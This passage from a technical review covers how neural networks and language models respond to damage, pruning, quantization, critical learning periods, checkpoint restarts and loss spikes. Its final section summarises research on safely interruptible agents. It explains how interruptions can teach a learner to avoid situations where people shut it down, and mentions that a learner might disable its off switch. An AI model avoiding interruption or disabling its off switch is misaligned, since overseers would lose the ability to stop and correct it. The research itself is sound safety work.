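The researchers also report complete recovery after training on examples from the tests, with other examples held back for scoring. The grammar score reached 98.9%, far above the undamaged model's 75.4%, which mostly shows the effect of practice on the test. Measuring recovery would require giving the undamaged model the same practice, and the study reports no such comparison.

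Retraining can work very well when the new task needs less of the original model. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) pruned language models and then trained them to turn texts into lists of numbers, for uses such as search. Removing 30% to 50% of the model did little harm, though it is unclear whether the pruned models could still write good text.

### Pruning and low precision before or after training

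In the 2002 simulations, deleting connections after training did far more harm than deleting them before. Pruning research can produce the opposite result. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), Frankle and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which weights to delete before training, and all of them gave less accurate networks than deleting the smallest weights after training and then training further.

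The two results are compatible. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith deleted connections at random and allowed no learning after the late damage. Engineers who prune a trained network can choose weights that matter little, and further training repairs some of the harm. Before training, they have much less information about which weights will matter. Frankle and colleagues found that they could shuffle the deletions made before training within each layer without making the network worse, so the early methods were useful for deciding how many weights each layer needed, but not which ones.

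Low precision allows a similar comparison, because engineers can round the weights of a finished model or train a model with rounded weights from the start. The small network with two weights of 1.5 correctly turns an input of 2 into 6. If only whole numbers are available, rounding both weights up to 2 changes the output to 8. A network trained with whole numbers can settle on weights of 1 and 2 and still output 6.

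Training with low precision also does harm, which *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) describes as a reduction in the model's effective size. If a certain precision halved the effective size, a model with a billion weights would perform like an ordinary one with half a billion. This resembles the loss of capacity from early damage to connections. When engineers round a finished model, the harm depends on how sensitive its trained weights are to small changes.

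### Long pretraining and fragile models

More pretraining normally makes a model better, but it can also make it easier to damage. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two checkpoints of OLMo-1B, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and one on 3 trillion. The later checkpoint was the better base model, but after the same kind of fine-tuning it scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on a test of science questions. A version with seven billion weights showed no such reversal at up to 3 trillion tokens.

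They also added random noise to the weights of much smaller models, and the same amount of noise did more harm the longer a model had trained. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found a similar pattern with quantization, which did more harm to models trained on more data but less harm to larger models. The paper suggests that longer training packs more information into the weights, so changing any of them destroys more. If so, more training data would eventually make the quantized model worse.

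Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain fragility in terms of how steeply the loss curves around the trained weights. For a small change to a well-trained model,

increase in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (size of the change)²

where the curvature is measured in the direction of the change. The network with one weight has a loss of (2w − 6)², which has a curvature of 8. Moving w from 3 to 3.1 raises the loss from 0 to 0.04. If the input were 4 and the target 12, the right weight would still be 3, but the curvature would be 32 and the same change would raise the loss to 0.16. Both networks are perfect until somebody changes them, so an ordinary test would not reveal that one is four times as fragile.

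This fragility may come mainly from the period that usually ends training, when the learning rate falls, rather than from the amount of data. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, found that this period caused most of the harm from quantization. They tracked that harm throughout the training of SmolLM3, an open model with three billion weights. After an early rise, it stayed fairly constant over trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the rate fell.

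The same researchers trained small models on between 10 and 100 billion tokens, and the harm after the final fall in learning rate was about the same for all of them. They also repeated part of the analysis from *Scaling Laws for Precision*. With the original schedule, in which the learning rate falls gradually throughout training, the harm again increased with more data. With a constant rate and a short fall at the end, it increased more slowly in one model and stayed level in another.

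Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, offer a reason why a falling learning rate would matter. Training can only settle where the curvature is below about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In the one-weight network, η must therefore stay below 2/8 = 0.25, because a larger step overshoots the right weight by more each time. The more sharply curved version needs η below 0.0625. A high learning rate therefore keeps training away from sharply curved regions, and a falling one allows training to enter them. Rofin and colleagues note that nobody has proved large language models follow this rule, though several experiments fit it.

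Springer and colleagues had tried to rule out the learning rate as a cause by reducing it to zero at the end of every small-model run. But they spread the reduction over the length of the run, so longer runs also spent more steps at low rates. Their finding that longer-trained models can be more fragile still holds, but it does not show that the extra data caused the fragility.

Watts and colleagues tried to reduce fragility directly. Their method shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies the correction to the original weights. This favours weights that still work after a small disturbance. They used the method for the last 50 billion tokens of training on a model that had already seen 4 trillion. Compared with a model trained using the standard recipe, it lost 31% less of its earlier ability after fine-tuning on mathematics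 and 40% less after 4-bit quantization. In their smaller models, the method gave a similar or slightly worse loss before any fine-tuning, so comparing only the base models would have favoured the more fragile ones.

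## Early deficits that later training may not repair

If surgeons remove a child's cataract too late, the eye may never see sharply, even though light now reaches it normally. Kittens that grow up with one eye covered have similar trouble. The usual explanation is that biochemical changes make connections in the brain harder to modify with age. Artificial networks have no such biochemistry, so Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether a temporary fault early in training could still cause lasting harm.

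### Blurred pictures at the start of training

Researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each picture from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. Each network trained on the blurred pictures for t₀ epochs, or full passes through the training pictures, and then on the clear ones for 160 epochs. Every network had the same amount of clear training, however long the blur had lasted.

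If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network never became as accurate as one trained only on clear pictures. In the worst cases, it made three times as many errors.

In that experiment, a longer blur also ended later, so its length and timing changed together. To separate the two, the researchers blurred the pictures for exactly 40 epochs and varied the starting point. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, in the middle of the period when accuracy normally rises fastest. The same 40 epochs of blur did little or no harm late in training. A second kind of image classifier also had a critical period, as did a simpler network that read handwritten digits. The harm grew with the number of layers.

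Some faults that look worse than blur did no lasting damage. The researchers turned all the pictures upside down, or shuffled the class names so that, for example, every cat was labeled a truck. The network recovered soon after they corrected the fault. An upside-down picture has as much fine detail as an upright one, and a network trained with shuffled names can keep nearly everything it has learned about pictures and relearn only which name goes with which class. Labels that stay wrong for the whole run are a different problem, because no correct training follows them.

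Replacing the pictures with random noise caused lasting harm, but less than blurring them did. Achille and colleagues explain that the network learns nothing about real pictures from noise, but learns from blurred pictures that fine detail does not exist. The network's first layer supports this explanation. Many of its units normally respond to fine patterns, but after long training on blurred pictures the units responded only to smooth ones, and 160 epochs of training on clear pictures did not change that.

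### Fisher information

Achille and colleagues looked for the cause in how strongly the network's predictions depend on its weights. If a small change to a weight alters the predictions a great deal, the network relies on that connection. The Fisher information measures this. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the network gives to label y for picture x. The Fisher information matrix is

F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ]

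where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. E is an average over the training pictures and over labels drawn at random from the network's own predictions, not over the true labels. If somebody changes the weights by a small amount δ, the predictions shift by an amount proportional to δᵀFδ. The matrix has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it too large to compute, so the researchers used its trace, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal:

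tr(F) = E[‖∇log p(y|x)‖²]

The Fisher information is the average squared length of the gradient. For a network with one weight w that chooses between two labels and gives the first label probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), it is p(1 − p)x². With an input of 1 and a weight of 0, p is 0.5 and the Fisher information is 0.25. With a weight of 4, p is 0.98 and the Fisher information is 0.018, so a small change to the weight hardly affects the prediction.

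In normal training, the trace rose steeply while accuracy was improving fastest, then fell as the gains became small. The harm done by a 40-epoch blur varied with its timing in much the same way, peaking when the trace peaked. The researchers also measured each layer's share of the trace. A normal network relied mostly on its middle layers, while one trained on blurred pictures for 100 epochs relied on its last layers, even after the blur ended. If the blur ended earlier, the network shifted back towards the middle layers. Flipping the pictures barely affected the shares.

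Achille and colleagues conclude that a network distributes its work among its layers early in training and later loses the ability to redistribute it. The measurements fit this account but do not establish it, because the main evidence is that two curves have a similar shape after a fit with three adjustable constants. A falling trace does not have to mean that the connections have become fixed, because it also falls when a network becomes more confident, as the one-weight example illustrates. The damaged networks finished with a higher trace than normal ones, which suggests that the loss curved more steeply around their weights, but the researchers warn that this may be a by-product and not the cause of the networks' errors.

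### Competition in deep linear networks

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for the simplest network that has a critical period. A deep linear network passes signals through several layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them, so a single layer could compute the same function. This linearity rules out some possible causes of critical periods, such as units that get stuck at their output limits. The researchers also ruled out changes in the learning rate by keeping it constant.

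The first network had two pathways from input to output, A and B, rather like two eyes. The researchers stopped B from learning for a while and then let it learn again. When each pathway had four layers, blocking B for the first 150 epochs left A to learn every feature of the task. A block in the middle of training affected only the features that the network had not yet learned, and a late block had a negligible effect.

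An early difference between pathways has a larger lasting effect in deeper networks. Suppose the two pathways must together supply an output of 1, and a short block on B leaves A supplying 0.04 and B 0.01. If each pathway has a single weight, both grow by the same amount after the block ends, reaching about 0.515 and 0.485. If each has two equal weights in a row, the correction to one weight is multiplied by the size of the other, so a pathway that supplies four times as much also grows four times as fast. With small training steps, the two end at 0.8 and 0.2. Further layers make the final split even more unequal.

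B never lost the ability to learn. When Kleinman and colleagues also prevented A from learning one particular feature, B learned only that feature after its release. A had already learned the others, which removed the error that would have driven B to learn them.

Both pathways together still gave the right output, so the unusual division of labour between them did not reduce this network's accuracy. The researchers studied accuracy with a different task, in which a network was given 2,000 of the 10,000 numbers in a table and had to fill in the rest. The table was a mixture of five underlying patterns. Networks with two or three layers did worse on this task if they had first been trained for a long time on a table with ten patterns, even after 30,000 further epochs. Earlier training on a table with two or five patterns did no harm. A network kept surplus patterns from the ten-pattern table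 if they happened to fit the numbers it was given. When it was given 3,000 or 4,000 numbers, the surplus patterns no longer fitted and the harm disappeared.

The early deficit did not harm the one-layer network, but that network cannot fill in the missing numbers even after normal training, so there was no ability for the deficit to damage. The comparison between two and three layers is better evidence that depth increases the harm. However, the researchers measured harm relative to normal training, where the three-layer network's error was already hundreds of times smaller than the two-layer network's.

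### Restarting the learning rate

In the original blur experiments, the learning rate fell by 3% after every epoch, including those with blurred pictures. A network that began with blurred pictures therefore learned from the clear ones in smaller steps than a network that saw clear pictures from the start. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the main experiment and found the same lasting deficit. The learning rate started at 0.1 and had fallen to about 0.005 after 100 blurred epochs. When Pawlak reset it to 0.1 as the clear pictures were introduced, the deficit almost disappeared.

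Achille and colleagues had addressed this objection by running one version at a constant learning rate, and the critical period remained. But that rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting value, and Pawlak found that networks recovered better the higher the rate was after the blur. A constant low rate may therefore keep a network from recovering, just as a falling one does. This would fit Rofin and colleagues' argument that high learning rates keep training away from sharply curved regions of the loss surface, but Pawlak did not measure the curvature.

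The same blur can therefore cause a deficit under one learning schedule and mostly a delay under another. But repairing Pawlak's networks still took 160 epochs of clear pictures after the restart, as many as training a new network would have taken.

He also tried other kinds of damage without the restart. At moderate strength, changes in brightness did no lasting harm, fog and motion blur reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, and pixelation and heavy image compression reduced it by more. Random noise added to the pictures did the most harm at moderate strength when it lasted 140 epochs, but at high strength it did less harm than blur or pixelation. The network cannot learn much that is false from a picture with almost no information left in it, as with the pictures made of pure noise.

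Restarting the learning rate helped less when Pawlak had corrupted only some of the classes. These networks often misclassified pictures from the clean classes as belonging to corrupted ones, though overall accuracy stayed high.

### Warm starting

Correct data can also do lasting harm if the network starts with too little of it. Companies that collect new data every day would like to continue training yesterday's model on the larger dataset, which is called warm starting. (Reloading a checkpoint after a crash is different because training normally continues on the same data.) *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) compared networks trained on half of CIFAR-10 until they stopped improving, and then on all of it, with networks trained on the full dataset from the start.

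Both groups learned the training pictures perfectly, but the warm-started ones did worse on new pictures. With one common training algorithm, their accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 56.2% for the other group. With another, it was 74.4% compared with 78.0%. The gap was much smaller, and sometimes absent, with an easier set of pictures. Training for a few epochs on the first half of the pictures was enough to cause some harm. In Pawlak's experiments, starting with only 1,000 pictures, 2% of the collection, did more harm than any of the image corruptions, but restarting the learning rate completely removed that harm.

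Ash and Adams also found settings that closed the gap, but the networks then took about as long to train as new ones. Their final weights bore little resemblance to the weights they had started with, which suggests that they had recovered by forgetting the first round of training. The researchers wanted to keep what the network had learned without keeping its handicap. Before each new round, they therefore changed every weight w by the rule

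w ← λw + noise

where λ is between 0 and 1 and the noise is a small random number, zero on average. They called this "shrink and perturb".

In simple networks, shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves the network's decisions unchanged and only lowers its confidence. In networks whose units squeeze their sums into the range from 0 to 1, it also makes learning easier by moving the units away from the limits, where they barely respond. For example, lowering a unit's sum from 6 to 3 makes it respond about 18 times as strongly to a small change. The method closed the gap in several tests while keeping much of the saving in time.

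### Losing the ability to learn

A network that learns many tasks in succession can gradually become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, where a network gets worse at tasks it has already learned. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. In an earlier version of the study, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, which is about the accuracy of a linear network.

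In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on five classes of pictures, then added five more at a time. Up to 40 classes, the network was more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same classes. By 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower.

Performance can also deteriorate when the task stays the same. In reinforcement learning, a simulated ant rewarded for walking forwards improved for about three million training steps and then got worse. After 20 million, it failed every time. A reinforcement learner's behaviour affects the data it receives, so its training data changes as its behaviour changes, even if the environment does not.

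By then, most of the units in the ant's network had become almost inactive, and its weights had grown steadily. The remedies counteract these changes. Penalizing large weights often preserved the ability to learn, as did shrink and perturb. The most reliable method was the researchers' own "continual backpropagation", which regularly gives a tiny fraction of the least-used units new random weights. Some popular techniques, including the training algorithm Adam, made the problem worse.

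Results from deep linear networks suggest that loss of plasticity and critical periods are different phenomena. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives a theoretical argument and experiments showing that these networks do not lose plasticity, yet Kleinman and colleagues found critical periods in them. A network can apparently remain able to learn and still keep a poor solution, because that solution already fits its training data.

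### Tests in language models

People who start a second language after childhood usually learn it less well, but they rarely forget their first. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested for both effects in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two older language models with 125 to 137 million weights. Some copies were trained on German or Finnish for six epochs and then on English for six. Others were trained on both languages from the start, and each language supplied 600 million tokens in all cases.

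The models differed from people in both respects. Models that started English late learned it as well as models trained on it from the beginning, or slightly better, and they forgot almost all of their first language. Extending the training to 48 epochs per language did not produce a critical period either.

The researchers could create one artificially. While a model learned English, they added a penalty to its loss:

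λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight at the end of first-language training and Fᵢ is its Fisher information, so the weights that mattered most for the first language became the hardest to change. The model then kept part of its first language but learned English much worse, and longer training barely helped. Making the important weights hard to change is therefore enough to cause a deficit, but ordinary training did not make them hard to change.

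Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, found no clear critical period in models that learn from recorded speech. Starting the second language later again tended to help the models learn it. Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, examined changes inside a model with seven million weights, but they ran each condition only once and did not vary when the second language began.

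These results do not rule out lasting harm from bad text early in training. Training first on German is a poor counterpart to training first on blurred photographs, because German has all the complexity of a real language and may teach a model much that is useful for English. A closer test, which none of the three studies tried, would begin with text that lacks something important, such as correct word order, and then switch to normal text. Constantinescu and colleagues also gave the model a new optimizer for the second language. If that restarted the learning rate too, as a new run normally does, their standard procedure already included Pawlak's repair.

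The amount of data is another reason to expect less harm in large language models. The image networks went through the same pictures 160 times or more, whereas developers of language models usually have far more varied data and repeat it less. In Kleinman and colleagues' table task, more data eliminated the effect. But that was a small linear network, and nobody has shown how much text a language model would need for the same result.

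*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) provides more direct evidence that language models lose plasticity. The researchers trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated this cycle up to 48 times with new text. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell.

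At first, experience with other languages helped most models to learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly, the smallest after one cycle and one with 83 million weights after seven. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began was roughly

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts that it would begin after 1.8 trillion tokens in a model with a billion weights and after about 9 trillion in one with seven billion. This roughly agrees with Springer and colleagues, who saw consistent harm from long pretraining only in the smaller of these two sizes. However, the prediction extends well beyond the largest model in the experiment, and Springer and colleagues measured something different.

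Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language were not the only cause. A falling learning rate, which Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues blamed for most of the harm from quantization, cannot explain the loss, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues held the rate constant after a short warm-up. They also measured the size of the weights, the number of inactive units and the behaviour of the attention heads, but none of these matched the decline in every model. The decline was small enough that differences between successive training languages often hid it.

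## Training runs that are stopped and restarted

A large training run usually stops many times before it finishes. After most stops, engineers reload a checkpoint and continue. If everything is restored, the pause only delays training. Sometimes the restart loses something, such as the optimizer state or a few layers of the network. Other runs end early and never resume. In reinforcement learning, somebody may also interrupt the learner in the middle of a task, which can teach it unintended habits.

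### What a checkpoint must contain

The weights alone are not enough to resume a run. *MoFa* (2025) lists the weights, the optimizer state and the seeds of the random-number generators as the complete state of a run. The program also needs a record of its place in the learning-rate schedule and in the training data.

| What the restart loses | Effect on the resumed run |
|---|---|
| Weights | The network has to learn everything again |
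| Optimizer state | The first steps can be far too large |
| Place in the learning-rate schedule | Steps are too large or too small for that stage of training |
| Place in the data | The network sees some examples again and may miss others |
| Random seeds | Shuffling and other random choices differ from the original run |

Some of these losses are mild. New random seeds change the run but don't make it worse on average. Losing the place in the data matters more when it happens repeatedly, because a run that returns to the first document after every crash may never get through all the data. Resetting the learning rate to its starting value can undo fine adjustments, although in Pawlak's experiments the same reset repaired most of the harm from blurred pictures.

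The optimizer state is easy to overlook because a network gives the same answers without it. For each weight, the common algorithm Adam updates its running averages of the gradient g and of its square like this:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam starts m and v at zero, so it divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the start. This bias correction matters only at first. Adam then moves the weight by η × m/√v, using the corrected values and a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.

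Suppose a weight's gradient averages 0.01 and has a root-mean-square of 0.1. After long training, Adam's running average of the gradient, m, is about 0.01, and the square root of its running average of the squared gradient, √v, is about 0.1. A normal step is therefore 0.1η, where η is the learning rate. On the first step after a reset, the averages contain only one gradient, g. With β₁ = 0.9, m is 0.1g, and Adam's bias correction divides it by 1 − 0.9 to give g. The corrected v is g² for the same reason. The step is therefore η × g/|g|, which is ten times the normal size. If the gradients follow a bell curve, the step also has about a 46% chance of going in the wrong direction.

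Engineers can avoid the large steps by lowering the learning rate before a reset and raising it gradually afterwards. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes using this method on the largest of six open language models, which has 375 billion weights. When the developers changed its training data, they kept the weights, discarded the optimizer state and restarted at a ten-thousandth of the normal learning rate, returning to the full rate over 1,000 steps. After 100 steps the rate was only about a tenth of its peak, and Adam's averages had practically recovered. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps before the reset and 1.10 over the first 100 after it, but the change of data could explain that rise by itself.

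### Crashes in large runs

In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) described training a language model with 175 billion weights on 992 chips over two months. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. *opt 175b*, a set of notes on the run, uses the total amount of computation to estimate that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time.

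Later runs lost much less time, even on more chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of pretraining a model with 405 billion weights on about 16,000 chips. The job stopped 466 times. Forty-seven stops were planned, for example to update software, and 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected stops. Software handled nearly all the stops, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. More than 90% of the elapsed time still went into useful training.

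Automatic recovery accounts for much of the improvement in training uptime. *HLAT* (2024), which describes a model trained on Amazon's chips, reports that the system was running 77.83% of the time in an experimental run without automatic recovery and 98.81% of the time in the main run with it.

Each crash also loses the steps since the last checkpoint. The K2-Horizon developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. If crashes come at random moments, the average loss is 125 steps, which for the largest model is 4.2 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of its pretraining. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that two early runs with longer gaps between checkpoints lost substantial progress. Their developers soon shortened the intervals and made jobs save their work before a planned stop.

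All these figures measure time, and the evidence that the finished models were unharmed is indirect. A direct comparison would need a second run of the same size without interruptions, which is hard to arrange when hardware fails every few hours. Zhang and colleagues compared their model with GPT-3, a similarly sized model from another developer. Their model roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tasks and did worse on three, but the two models had different training data, so a small loss from restarts could not be detected this way.

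A complete checkpoint lets a paused run continue with the same calculations, which is the main reason to think pauses are harmless. That reasoning fails if an undetected hardware error has already corrupted the checkpoint.

### Rewinding after a loss spike

Engineers also return to a checkpoint when the loss suddenly rises. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, had roughly 20 such spikes, according to *COPUS* (2026). Its developers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate instead and restarted from an earlier point where the network's internal signals still looked healthy.

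A network never learns from data that is skipped. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes training runs for the Ling models in which the developers skipped the affected update but put its data back into later batches. It distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push test scores close to chance. *K2-V2* (2025) likewise reports letting a narrow spike pass but rewinding the run after a cluster of wide ones.

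There is some direct evidence that brief spikes do no lasting harm. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model for text and biological molecules, reports leaving all spikes alone during training. Checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike had essentially the same loss on held-out data, though an average loss could hide harm to a narrow skill. Other spikes do harm training. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), a run continued after a spike but never recovered, and the researchers could not trace the problem to any particular training example.

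Pretraining of the largest K2-Horizon model restarted 40 times from a checkpoint older than the latest one, once going back 4,217 steps. In the first of the model's two training phases, 184 of 267 spike episodes occurred in stretches of training that the developers later discarded, so the finished model's loss curve shows fewer than a third of them.

Rewinding did not always work, because a complete checkpoint also saves whatever has made the run unstable. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The developers resumed from step 199,500, but the loss spiked again at step 199,538 in five of the six attempts that reached it. The run got past this point only after they went back to step 196,000. It then got stuck near step 200,520, where it resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before an engineer went back to an earlier one.

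In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) used high learning rates to provoke spikes in much smaller models and tested remedies. Skipping the batches that triggered a spike and restoring an earlier optimizer state only postponed the next spike. They conclude that the cause lies partly in the weights or the optimizer state, not only in the data.

They also studied runs that look healthy for most of training before the loss begins to rise for good. In these runs, the network's scores for possible next tokens drift towards very large numbers. Large scores would be harmless with exact arithmetic, because only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. But a common 16-bit format can store only every second whole number between 256 and 512. Scores of 300 and 301 can therefore be rounded to the same value, although the second token should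 be 2.7 times as probable as the first. Calculating the final layer with 32 bits kept these runs stable. Rewinding by a few hundred steps would probably not help, since the drift builds up over much of the run.

Some spikes may help by moving a network to a region where the loss is less sharply curved. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two weights, in which the steps are too large for the curvature of the loss. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the weights then settle where the curvature is 2.01, just below the limit that Rofin and colleagues described, which here is 2/η = 2.11. If spikes in large models worked this way, rewinding would return the network to the more sharply curved region, but the cause of those spikes is still unknown.

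### Recovery without a full checkpoint

Developers often split a large network into stages of consecutive layers and give each stage to different machines. If all the machines for one stage disappear, its latest weights disappear too. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, replaced a lost stage i with a weighted average of its neighbours and then continued training:

Wᵢ = (aWᵢ₋₁ + bWᵢ₊₁) / (a + b)

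Here a and b are the squared lengths of the neighbours' latest gradients, so the neighbour with more left to learn gets more weight. This worked better than copying one neighbour, and much better than starting the stage from random weights. The first and last stages have only one neighbour each. In an extended version, the researchers swapped the order of the first two stages and of the last two when processing half of the data, so that each learned to do some of its neighbour's work.

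The researchers tested the methods with simulated failures. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, each stage had a 16% chance of failing per hour. After 30,000 steps, the model's perplexity on web text was 17.59 with simple averaging and 17.07 with the extended version, compared with 16.07 without failures. They stopped there because of limited resources, so it is unclear whether more training would have closed the remaining gap.

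Failures appear to have delayed learning in a smaller model, which had 500 million weights. With a 5% failure rate and simple averaging, it reached the same validation loss as a model that lost nothing, but the reported times imply that it took about 14,500 steps instead of 10,000. The training had clearly repaired most of the damage, although the verb simulations showed that equal loss does not guarantee equal skills.

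The method took 368 hours, compared with 558 for ordinary checkpoints. However, the comparison run saved a checkpoint only every 100 steps, or about every two and a half hours, and saving more often would have reduced the difference.

### Runs that end early

A network whose training stops early lacks whatever it would have learned last, and the order of learning depends partly on the developers' plan. Llama 3 learned to handle long texts near the end of pretraining, when its developers increased the maximum length from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000 in six stages. If they had stopped before those stages, the model would have had broad knowledge but no training on long texts.

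The K2-Horizon developers tested their largest model after each of four stages that followed pretraining. Between the first and the last, its score on difficult science questions rose from 70.7 to 84.9 and its score on competition mathematics from 81.3 to 92.5. General knowledge barely changed, from 89.1 to 89.5, and school mathematics fell slightly, from 95.7 to 95.1. A model stopped after the first stage would therefore have had nearly the same general knowledge but considerably weaker advanced reasoning. Each stage used different data, so stopping early under a different training plan could have left the model weak in different areas.

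The exact stopping point also matters. During the fourth stage, scores on a reasoning test and a coding test fell sharply, then recovered by the next checkpoint. Stopping the run during that drop would have produced a model that did worse on both tests than one trained slightly longer.

The learning process itself partly determines the order in which a model learns things. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, by Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, compared checkpoints of OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion weights. At the same perplexity, models of different sizes were improving most on similar tokens. In this respect, a large model stopped early resembles a smaller one trained for longer.

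A model stopped halfway through a long run also differs from one trained on a schedule half as long. Llama 3's learning rate was scheduled to fall from 0.00008 to 0.0000008 along a smooth curve. Halfway along that curve, it is still about 50 times its final value, so the weights have not had the small adjustments that normally end training. The stopped model should therefore be less capable than one that finished the shorter schedule. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues traced most of the harm from rounding a model's weights to the fall in learning rate, so the stopped model may also lose less from rounding.

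A skill that a model never learned can look like one that it lost, as in the models of surface dyslexia. But damage to a finished model removes whatever depended on the damaged parts, including things the model learned early. An unfinished model still has everything it learned, and if its developers kept a complete checkpoint, they can resume the original training plan so that the model can then learn the skills it lacks.

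### Interruptions that the learner experiences

When a pretraining run crashes and resumes from a checkpoint, the network has no experience of the crash to learn from, but a robot that learns by acting can learn from being switched off in the middle of a task. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, an unwanted behavior caused by the interruptions rather than by an incorrect reward. In other situations, a learner might find a way to disable its off switch.

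Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the learner's behaviour, not as an event in its environment. When somebody presses a button to interrupt the learner, it follows a different set of rules, such as "stop moving", with probability θ. They call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act in the way that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

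Whether this works depends on how the learner estimates the value of an action. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table with a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. After each action they move that value towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest value available in the next situation)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the value of the action that the learner takes next)

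Here r is the reward and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of future rewards. The difference matters because an interruption changes the next action.

In a small example from the paper, the discount factor γ is 0.5. In the first situation, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and changes nothing, while action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to a second situation, where a gives 1 again. An interruption in the second situation forces the learner to take b, which gives no reward there. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always choosing b is worth 1.8.

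Suppose the learner already has the correct values and somebody interrupts it in the second situation. Q-learning ignores the forced action and uses the best one available, which is worth 2, so its target for the first action a is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, as before. Sarsa uses the forced action, which is worth only 1 (nothing now and 0.5 × 2 later), so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If interruptions happen half the time, Sarsa's average target for a is 1.75. Its target for choosing b first and a afterwards is 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so it starts to prefer b and avoids the situation where people interrupt it.

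A small change repairs Sarsa by making it calculate the target with an action drawn from its own rules instead of the one that the interruption forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias.

Their proof for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa requires several conditions:

- There is a finite number of situations, and the learner can get from any one to any other.
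- Rewards stay within fixed limits, and learning rates shrink at a suitable speed.
- The learner tries every action in every situation infinitely often, while its deliberate exploration gradually fades.
- The probability θ starts below 1 and rises towards 1, because constant interruption could prevent the learner from exploring.

The last condition means the learner must sometimes ignore the button. On one schedule the proof allows, θ = 1 − 1/log t, it would still ignore the button about 7% of the time after a million steps. Other schedules reduce this share but slow exploration. The guarantee concerns only the long run, so it does not limit how biased the learner may be before then. Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealized learner in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, but no real computer could run that learner.

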